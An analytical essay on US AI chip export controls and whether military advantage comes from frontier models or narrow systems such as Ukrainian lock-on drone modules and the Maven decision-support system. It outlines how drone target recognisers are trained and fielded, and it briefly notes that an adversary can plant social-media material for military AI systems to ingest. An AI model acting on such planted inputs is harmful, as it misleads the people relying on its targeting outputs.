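# Will military advantage from AI come from frontier models or from fielded narrow systems?

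## The dispute and the chip rules behind it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Two administrations have justified these chip controls mainly on military grounds, arguing that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would gain from the chips or from the AI that Chinese companies build with them. The strength of that justification depends on whether military advantage comes from frontier models or narrow systems. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and developers train them with very large amounts of computing power. Engineers build narrow systems for a single task, such as recognising vehicles or steering a drone in its last seconds of flight.

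Those who expect the advantage to come from narrow systems start with what armies already use. A drone that stays on its target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot needs a camera, a small processor and a model that can recognise a few kinds of object, all of which are easy to get. The hard part is making such drones in large numbers and changing their software and tactics as fast as the enemy adapts. A rival with a much more capable model in a data centre has no advantage until somebody has put that capability into equipment and soldiers have learned to use it, and by then the war may be over. They argue that export controls on data-centre chips do little to restrict such systems, so the controls reduce American companies' sales and leave the PLA free to build the AI that matters in combat.

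Those who expect military advantage to come from frontier models reply that this describes the present generation of AI, and that chip policy has to look further ahead. They argue that an enemy can find a counter to a system that does one thing, whereas the same frontier model can look for weaknesses in software, sift intelligence, draft plans and write the code for the next narrow system, and its successors will do each of these better. In the strongest version of the argument, models eventually do most of the research behind new weapons, and the side that gets there first gains a growing lead in every field at once. Such models need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that the United States, Japan and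 the Netherlands account for nearly 90 percent of global sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. That lets governments withhold computing power, which is harder to do with talent and ideas because they cross borders easily.

The two camps can agree on most facts about today's wars and still disagree about export controls, because they are thinking of different years and different chips. Both can use an example from *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), in which Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said technology restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. Sullivan offered this as proof that export controls hurt, but a sceptic can answer that Russia kept fighting with those chips.

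### Training, inference and the chips they run on

An AI model is a computer program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on its user's input. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the chip rules, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) how a developer makes a model. The developer first designs the arrangement of the operations and writes it in code. At that stage the outputs are largely meaningless. The developer then trains the program by feeding it large quantities of data, while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts numerical parameters, called weights, so that later outputs improve. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run the model without paying for the training. Engineers use the term "inference" for running the finished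 model.

Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. It can be counted in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training is the more concentrated use, since a frontier model requires large clusters of advanced chips working together. The Bureau noted that leading developers had raised the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. A single inference takes little compute by comparison, but a widely used frontier model performs inference over and over, in data centres, on the same sort of chips. A country short of those chips therefore has trouble both training and running frontier models.

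The developer of a narrow system trains it once, often on modest hardware, and loads the weights onto an edge chip, a small processor that runs the model on the drone, missile or vehicle itself. A small vehicle recogniser typically performs ten billion operations on each frame of video, so at thirty frames a second it needs 0.3 trillion operations per second.

The export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for a chip with very high performance for its area. With 16-bit numbers, a TPP of 4,800 is 300 trillion operations per second, a thousand times what the recogniser needs. A drone that also has to navigate will need more computing power than the recogniser alone, so the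 gap is smaller in practice. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 15,800.

### How the stated reason moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT made large language models famous. AI has a modest place in the rule, as one of the things that fast computers make possible. The Bureau was concerned with present uses. It wrote that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning and logistics, and of autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognise and counter enemy signals. It wrote that China was also using them for calculations in the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens.

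Much of that list has little to do with the dispute between frontier models and narrow systems. Simulating a nuclear explosion on a supercomputer doesn't involve training a model. The Bureau put four Chinese organisations on its trade blacklist in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear explosive work, and it cited them in 2022 as part of its case.

The rule covered China as a whole, and the Bureau said it would presume against granting most licences. It justified this broad scope by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, which makes the final use of an item hard to trace. Allen wrote that American firms had obeyed a ban on sales to military users before 2022, but resellers inside China had got the chips to the military anyway. He also explained why Washington deliberately continued to allow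 sales of weaker chips. Foreign competition would deprive Chinese chip designers of an easy home market for low-end chips, while the ban on equipment kept them from making high-end ones.

In its October 2023 rule, a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) repeated its concern with weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance, and added that AI models trained on advanced chips "can be used to improve the design and use" of all of them. It said China sought to develop and deploy such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In 2022 the Bureau had focused mainly on what the Chinese military computed with the chips. Now it was also concerned with what a developer could train on them, and that developer might be a commercial company with no plans to build weapons. The Bureau also extended the controls to more countries,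 revised the performance thresholds, and required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

In the diffusion framework of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced models. It argued that anyone who stole the weights could copy them and instantly send them anywhere. It exempted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and put no new limits on foreigners' use of American models through an app or a programming interface. Companies in the United States and eighteen friendly places could go on buying chips much as before. Most other countries would get a fixed allocation, and the rules for China would stay the same.

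In the same document, the Bureau changed how it described its first rule. In 2022 it had written that China *was using* the chips for military decision making, planning and other purposes. In 2025 it wrote that foreign military and intelligence services *would use* advanced AI for those purposes, and that the rule had aimed to stop them developing advanced AI capabilities of their own. The change may be only a drafter's paraphrase, but like the rest of the framework, it shifts the focus from present uses to future models.

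The framework never came into operation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the Bureau formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. The older rule on Chinese companies abroad survived. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the Bureau had confirmed in June 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply those companies anywhere outside the United States.

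In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for direct exports to China. It replaced the presumption against licences with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the new policy applies even to chips well inside the strictest category.

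The exporter must meet several conditions. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and the sale may not breach the controls on military users and uses. For these chips, that last condition restores the distinction between civilian and military buyers that Allen had judged unworkable. The Bureau cited the need to maintain "technological superiority" and the benefits of American leadership in AI as its reason.

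The most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026 and covers chips that never enter China. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter reports them.

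The Bureau said the restrictions were meant to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The harms it feared from those models included better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, and disinformation. It excluded the recommender systems used by shops and social media because it judged that they did not pose the same threat.

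The threshold is only 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which is roughly 760 H200 chips. In the 2025 framework, the Bureau estimated that by the end of 2026 even a cluster one generation behind the frontier would have about 4.3 billion TPP, some 350 times as much. The new rule therefore covers much more than the training of frontier models, including Chinese companies that want to run models on rented chips or train fairly small ones. The Bureau itself referred to "training or running" advanced models.

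The Bureau announced the November rule under the title *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adding that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule uses "super intelligence" because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with it, as set out in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A footnote in the rule cites that order for the change. The president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Apart from the new term, the November text carries on the reasoning of 2023 and 2025, so the term does not mean that the United States has begun to regulate chips for fear of machines cleverer than people.

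### Three aims

These texts support three different aims, and the same piece of evidence can count for one and against another.

The oldest aim is to deny the PLA the systems it wants now. It rests mainly on the list of present uses in the October 2022 rule. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security stated the underlying assumption that military and intelligence services could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips to further their capabilities. The PLA did want the chips. Allen cites Georgetown University researchers who reviewed 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* review that found that China's top nuclear weapons institute was a repeat buyer. The contracts are better evidence of demand than of purpose because, as Allen observes, the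 same chips are also used to simulate missiles and warheads. Enforcement would also have to be very strict, since the PLA could get the small quantities it needs through smugglers or rented servers.

Slowing China's frontier models is a separate goal. It is supported by the 2023 sentence about trained models, the 2025 framework's focus on large clusters and, most explicitly, the November 2026 rule. This goal covers any Chinese developer, whatever its ties to the armed forces, and depends on limiting the total compute those developers can assemble. A few thousand smuggled chips could equip a PLA laboratory well but make little difference to the race between the largest models. The controls could therefore slow China's frontier models even if they fail to deny the PLA what it wants now. If the PLA's useful AI is all narrow, China's best models could also fall years behind without making its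 drones any less capable.

The most ambitious aim is to keep a lead until the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most research and other skilled work and so fundamentally change an economy and a military. This aim has less official support. The usual source is Sullivan's speech of 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said that American policy had long used a "sliding scale" and had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that in foundational technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

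Sullivan's examples were advanced logic and memory chips. He listed AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and did not mention transformative AI or any point at which the lead would have served its purpose. Someone who expected transformative AI would want such a lead, but so would someone who only thought that chips underlie everything else. Believers in transformative AI add the "until" to the official position.

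The January 2026 rule fits Sullivan's formula badly, although it is also justified by appeal to American superiority. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule's conditions were meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States in a way that would harm national security. The United States can meet that standard with a narrow lead while selling many H200s. This is a large concession for anyone who thinks the size of the lead will matter greatly when transformative AI arrives, but it may not be one if the aim is only to stay ahead. PLA procurement and the quality of Chinese models can be at least partly observed today, but any estimate of how large a lead the United States will need for transformative AI depends on a forecast.

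## Narrow systems: how they work, what they need and what they have done in war

Most of the evidence on narrow systems in combat comes from Ukraine, and much of it concerns one device, an add-on that steers a small explosive drone into its target after the pilot has lost contact. The drone is usually a first-person-view (FPV) quadcopter, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Jammers break the link between pilot and drone by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable guns and vehicles, each protecting a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose contact in the last seconds before impact. Kateryna Bondar described the add-ons in a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with military officials and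 drone makers.

### From labelled images to impact

Training a model to recognise vehicles starts with images in which someone has drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled its type. In 2022 a team of Ukrainian volunteers, which later joined the defence ministry under the name Avengers, labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian equipment. The models became much less useful once Russian forces left the north and stopped driving freely along those roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which a tank can be tiny and at any angle, and had to label new data. It wrote common labelling rules and set aside test images that show the same tank in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. A drone company can now ask for footage that matches its camera and flying height, and train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system.

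Developers usually start with a network that has already been trained. They can take an open-source model, such as one from the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which finds all the objects in an image in a single pass, and train it further on military pictures. Training adjusts the weights until the network's boxes and labels come close to those a person made. It often takes hundreds of epochs, or runs through the whole collection. The Avengers team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

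The finished model has to fit on a light, low-power edge chip. Engineers usually compress it by rounding its weights, for example from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. That shrinks a model with 11 million weights from 44 megabytes to 11 and lets the chip use simpler, faster arithmetic. They may also delete parts of the network that contribute little. Both steps can reduce accuracy, so they test the model again before loading it onto a module about the size of a bar of soap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module, which includes a camera, costs $50 to $100.

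The pilot does nearly everything until the final approach. In The Fourth Law's demonstration, the pilot sees a truck in a magnified part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as its size and angle change. In each frame, the software finds the truck again, measures how far it has drifted from the drone's course, and corrects the course. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds, which allows about 320 corrections at thirty frames a second. If the pilot locked on from outside the jammer's range, losing the radio link no longer matters. By early 2025, Ukrainian systems could typically lock on from about one kilometre away, up from 300 metres.

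A tracker can do all this without recognizing its target as a truck. A second CSIS study by Bondar, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), describes the Molniya, a Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Its software follows whatever contrasting, moving object the operator has selected, without classifying it. The V2U, a more advanced Russian drone, searches for targets itself, using a trained YOLO network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Ukrainian specialists found modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025 but none in those from October and November. An operator cannot intervene without a modem, and Bondar concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

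Target recognition fails when the battlefield no longer looks like the training images. Both armies deploy inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and they keep changing their camouflage. Developers told CSIS that AI could recognize some disguises that fool people, but only if they kept retraining it on new footage. But Raikov, a Ukrainian practitioner, told the technology outlet Mezha in 2025 that the Russians had learned to hide so well that only a person could identify them as targets.

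Bad weather can stop both the tracker and the recogniser from seeing a target. When Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November 2026, Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian soldiers hit, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). The counts cover all drones, with and without AI, on only two days, so they are evidence about cameras more than about software. Even with a good lock, a drone may not destroy its target. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, will usually hit a tank but can't reliably hit the weak point needed to destroy it.

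### What a recogniser costs to train

A common rule of thumb puts the training cost of such a model at

3 × operations per forward pass × images × epochs.

A forward pass is one run of the network on one image. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which gives the factor of three.

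The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose the network performs 29 billion operations per image, about three times as many as the smallest recognisers, and the developer trains it on 100,000 labelled images for 300 epochs. The total is

3 × (2.9 × 10^10) × 10^5 × 300 ≈ 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

A single graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 3 × 10^13 operations per second finishes in about 87,000 seconds, or one day.

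President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the models it regulated most closely. That is some 40 million times as many operations as the recogniser needed, and frontier developers can now go well beyond it. The cluster one generation behind the frontier that the Commerce Department expected by the end of 2026 could perform about 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming its owner sustained a third of that rate, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in thirteen days and 7 × 10^26 in three months.

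The figures assumed for the recogniser could be badly wrong without changing the comparison much. An army that retrained a hundred versions every week for a year, to keep up with new camouflage and new cameras, would need 5,200 GPU-days. About fourteen such GPUs running continuously could do the work, at less than a seven-thousandth of the cost of a single 10^26-operation training run.

### Gupta and Reddie's two cases

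Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, build a wider argument on this disproportion in *The LLM Mirage* (2026). The title refers to the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Gupta and Reddie argue that an adversary can get weapons-grade capability from specialised data, efficient algorithms and hardware that anyone can buy. They object to using computing power as a substitute for testing what a system can do, though they don't call it irrelevant.

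Gupta and Reddie use the Ukrainian drone as one of their cases. They write that Ukraine is deploying models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Jetson Orin boards roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. The size gap is real but somewhat overstated, since developers also publish language models with only a few hundred million parameters. If the power ratio holds for total processing performance (TPP), the measure export rules use for chips, the board scores about 1,100, too low for the strictest category. Gupta and Reddie also write that Ukraine is doing this "at scale", which is harder to establish.

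Their other case is *Zhousidun*, a Chinese dataset of 608 images, mainly of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers. The name means "Zeus's shield" in Chinese and refers to Aegis, the ships' air-defence system. The images came from news sites, military web pages and Google Earth, and somebody, probably at ShanghaiTech University, had put them on a public website. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained a standard YOLO model on 557 of the images for 200 epochs, using ten Nvidia P100 GPUs, a model launched in 2016. That version of YOLO performs about 165 billion operations per image, so by the same rule of thumb the training took about 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or half an hour on the GPU in the example above.

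The model scored 0.93 on the 51 remaining pictures for mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as the model finds more of the objects and falls with false alarms. The team then built a three-dimensional scene of a destroyer in a moderate sea and tested the model on views like those from a drone or satellite, where its score fell to 0.45. The objects it marked were correct 87 percent of the time, but it found only 26 percent of the radars and launchers, and only 18 percent in views from nearly overhead. Gupta and colleagues thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model, but they expected that even a small set of real images could make it powerful.

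The experiment is good evidence that data was an obstacle and compute was not. It is weaker evidence of what China's navy is doing. In 2026 Gupta and Reddie described the dataset as made for a model that would identify and target parts of American and allied ships. The 2024 paper, which both co-wrote, was more cautious: the dataset's creator might have been a naval scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers.

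### Numbers, hit rates and costs

Ukraine keeps unusually detailed records of drone strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, reported 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by drone video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 800,000 well before the end of the year. Units have a reason to count generously because each confirmed strike earns points they can exchange for equipment, although the video requirement limits this. A larger problem is that the totals don't separate drones with AI guidance from those a pilot steered all the way.

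Figures for AI-guided drones alone are patchier. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, according to CSIS, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. One company, NORDA Dynamics, has since reportedly delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules to frontline units. Trench Art, a website that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that fly further behind the front.

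The best count for a single type of AI-guided weapon is for Russia's Molniya-2 drone. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches in September 2025, compared with some 400 of the older and more complex Lancet. She found that every mass-produced Molniya has machine-vision homing. The first version reportedly cost around $300, and one with better optics and a satellite link about $5,000, whereas a Lancet costs around $50,000.

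All this is recent. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that neither side's AI drones had made a measurable difference after more than four months of frontline trials, and one analyst thought the Russians had switched off the Lancet's AI feature. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, was still sceptical in June 2025, when it published a survey titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

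Bondar's 2025 study has the most widely useful estimate of how much the guidance helps. It puts the success rate of ordinary drones at 10 to 20 percent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 percent. These numbers come from interviews with people who fly or sell the systems, and no controlled trial supports them. The study also reports that tasks that took eight or nine drones now take one or two, but this is roughly what the success rates imply and may not be separate evidence. Highly skilled operators told CSIS that they succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI, so AI would only about double their success rate.

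Other reports point to smaller gains. David Hambling reported in *Forbes*, as summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025), that developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit described mixed results and still preferred human pilots. The HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, scored five hits in fourteen cases, according to a Ukrainian document sent to Germany's defence ministry. The document, reported by the German newspaper *Die Welt* and relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, attributed the failures mostly to technical faults such as unstable video. Helsing rejected the reports, according to the German broadcaster DW. With only fourteen cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 65 percent.

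An army has good reason to buy lock-on guidance even if the makers greatly exaggerate its hit rate, because a small improvement covers the price of the module. The cost per hit is the price of the drone divided by its hit rate. A hypothetical $500 drone that hits 15 percent of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. Adding a $100 module lowers that to $800 at a 75 percent hit rate, or to about $1,700 at the HX-2's 36 percent. The module breaks even at a hit rate of 18 percent.

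Pilots can also avoid jamming altogether by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unreels behind it. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of drones with such cables at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without giving a source. The cable adds weight and takes up room that could hold explosive. For a unit that has fibre, AI adds only range and payload, a much smaller benefit than the difference between 15 and 75 percent.

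Developers have also extended autonomy beyond the last few hundred metres. In 2026 Ukraine tested an interceptor that shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, with 95 percent of the engagement automated, according to Fedorov in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. She also cited a Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia attacked in daylight to calibrate the drones' optical guidance, using civilians' online videos to check the damage.

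### Does cheap mean beyond the reach of controls?

Even a $300 drone can depend on a part that few countries make. In a Ukrainian military intelligence database of electronics recovered from Russian weapons, Bondar identified 705 drone components that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States had made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units, while Chinese companies had made less than 9 percent of the total. Russia relied on Western electronics during the war and kept getting them, largely through China and Hong Kong, despite sanctions far broader than the chip controls on China.

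Substitutes make such parts even harder to deny. Kryzhanivska reported that Russia's autonomous guidance runs on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer popular with hobbyists, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. An army that lost access to the Jetson Orin would probably keep a basic ability to lock on to targets but lose some performance, though how much is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues noted that vision transformers, a newer type of network, beat YOLO by at least 17 percent on a standard benchmark, but are harder to train and don't suit the weak processors on small drones. A poor chip is enough to hit a truck, but better edge chips might make weapons noticeably better.

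Running the recogniser at headquarters instead of on the drone can take far more computing power. Ukraine's defence ministry has software that finds equipment in recorded drone video, but according to CSIS its staff use it only on the most difficult footage because it needs so much computing power. If an army ran the 29-billion-operation model on every frame from 10,000 4K cameras at once, the software would have to cut each frame into pieces and process them separately, because a 4K frame has about twenty times as many pixels as the image the model takes in. This would require about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second, enough to occupy nearly 6,000 of the GPUs in the earlier example or more than 500 H200s running at a third of their peak speed. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 starts to apply at a slightly higher level, roughly 760 H200s. Checking one frame in thirty would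 cut the requirement to about 200 of the smaller GPUs, so an army short of chips could check fewer frames before it had to give up the system altogether.

Swarms could need far more training than a recogniser, because their developers may let simulated drones learn by trial and error over an enormous number of attempts. If, as a rough guess, twenty drones learn together for a billion time steps and each processes one image per step, training would take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP with the same network and the same factor of three. That is nearly two years on the example GPU, not counting the compute needed to draw the simulated world or repeat failed runs. It is several hundred times the compute used to train the recogniser, but less than a fifty-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP.

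Real swarms are still at an early stage. CSIS described Ukrainian ones in early 2025 as small experiments, and Bondar found no sign that Russia had used the swarms that one of its large manufacturers had advertised since 2021. V2Us do fly in groups of six or seven and may recognise each other by markings on their wings, though she inferred this from footage and couldn't confirm it.

The compute needed to make synthetic training images varies widely. Rendering a ship from a three-dimensional model, as Gupta and colleagues did for their test, takes fairly little. A developer who wants thousands of realistic scenes with different weather, damage and camouflage may turn to a large image generator, which also takes compute to train. Weapons simulation needs the most. The nuclear and hypersonic calculations that worried US officials in 2022 each serve a single purpose but run on supercomputers,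 so a system with a narrow task can still need a great many chips.

### When both sides have the same drone

If a capability is so cheap that the enemy can't be kept from getting it, both sides will have it, and it may give neither a lasting advantage. The war in Ukraine has followed this pattern so far. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), both armies adapted commercial drones in 2022 and turned to jamming in 2023, Russia introduced fibre-optic drones in 2024, and by 2025 both were racing to build autonomous ones. Makarchuk, whom the outlet interviewed, said the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling despite all the improvements. We would expect this if each side counters the other's gains, although less experienced pilots or harder targets could also explain it.

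Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to slow the copying, because an enemy can replicate captured hardware within weeks, according to CSIS. The VGI-9's targeting function also won't start without a code. These measures may protect a particular product, but they haven't kept the capability from Russia, which wrote its own software and by 2025 was fitting homing to every Molniya.

A capability can be essential to both sides even when both have it. If one army gave up lock-on guidance, the other's jammers would again stop many of its drones. The argument that the gains cancel out is about relative advantage, and it works best for two armies with similar equipment. Gupta and Reddie point out that the United States and its rivals are equipped differently. American forces rely on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other expensive platforms, so a seeker that lets a weapon costing thousands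 of dollars destroy one costing millions hurts them more than it hurts their rivals, even if both sides have it. On this view, China does not need to lead in AI to make American ships and aircraft too costly to risk.

How far this carries over from Ukraine to the Pacific depends on range and navigation as well as the seeker. The twin-engined Molniya flies about 80 kilometres, too short a range to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Ukrainian drones have hit refineries more than 1,250 kilometres away, partly by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. But refineries are fixed targets, and drones flying over open water have no ground to compare with the images.

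## What frontier models already do for armed forces

Operators sending a drone over open water need to know roughly where the enemy's ships are. Intelligence staffs work that out from satellite images, radio intercepts, ship-tracking signals and written reports, many of them irrelevant and some of them false. Narrow systems can do part of the job, such as spotting ships in the images. Frontier models can help with much of the rest, because one model can handle text, pictures and computer code and takes instructions in ordinary language. Most of the public evidence on their military use concerns cyber operations and this kind of intelligence and command work.

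### From raw reports to a commander's decision

Commanders get this help through decision-support systems, software that combines information from many sources and proposes targets, plans or actions. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes what such a system does.

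The software's inputs include sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions and supplies of friendly units, the weather, orders and briefing slides, and sometimes social media posts and military chat. The software links items about the same thing, keeps the result up to date, and gives each user the part that matters for their job. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters sees the likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to fire on them. A logistics planner sees which units will soon run out of ammunition. Once someone makes a decision, the software can write the order in the right format and send it.

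A language model does only some of the work of planning a strike. Suppose a narrow vision model marks a possible missile launcher in a satellite image. The language model searches thousands of reports from the area, picks out an intercept and a two-day-old patrol report that may concern the same vehicle, and writes a paragraph for the targeting officer that cites both. An ordinary program then compares ranges and ammunition stocks and proposes a battery to fire. The officer checks the image and the reports, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that frontier models can process all this information faster and on a larger scale than human analysts.

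*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses with separate problems, and in this example a mistake could enter during either. The vision model may have marked a decoy. The language model may have combined two reports about different vehicles or invented a detail, and its paragraph will read as smoothly as a correct one. The officer can catch such mistakes only by checking the originals, which takes up some of the time the software saved.

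Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that targeting systems chain together several kinds of algorithm, each with low reliability and each building on the output of the others. If five stages are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all five are right only 77 percent of the time. People can raise that figure by checking the intermediate results. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models also give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems that use them. For example, an enemy who knows that a system takes in social media can post material for it to find.

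Human staffs make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The biggest change AI brings is speed. If the software proposes ten times as many targets and the same officers review them, each target gets a tenth of the attention. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly warns that the mismatch in pace between people and machines could lead the technology to drive human decisions, however tight the guardrails.

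### What the public record shows about American use

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This is poor evidence for frontier models, since Anthropic did not release its first Claude model until 2023. The gain presumably came from narrow AI, from better databases, networks and displays, and partly from nineteen years of ordinary progress in computing.

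Maven then spread quickly. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to the head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo on 9 March 2026 giving the services until the end of September to make Maven a "program of record", which brings stable funding. In December 2025 the Pentagon also launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots, mostly for office work.

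Officials have confirmed that US forces used AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that "advanced AI tools" could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In a briefing that CSET cites, he put the number of targets struck at 5,500.

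The link to Claude comes from press reporting by Bloomberg (2026), which said that Maven was widely used in the operations against Iran and had integrated Claude. This doesn't show that Claude proposed any of the targets, since staff could have used it to summarise reports or draft messages while older parts of Maven handled the targeting. RUSI noted that the United States had never before in its modern history carried out precision strikes at such a rate, and wrote that AI had "seemingly" enabled it. Larger stocks of weapons or a target list drawn up over many years could also help explain the pace.

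The evidence on Claude's use in Venezuela is thinner still. CSET, summarising an article in *The Hill*, mentions only "questions about its potential use" in an American raid there, without describing what Claude did.

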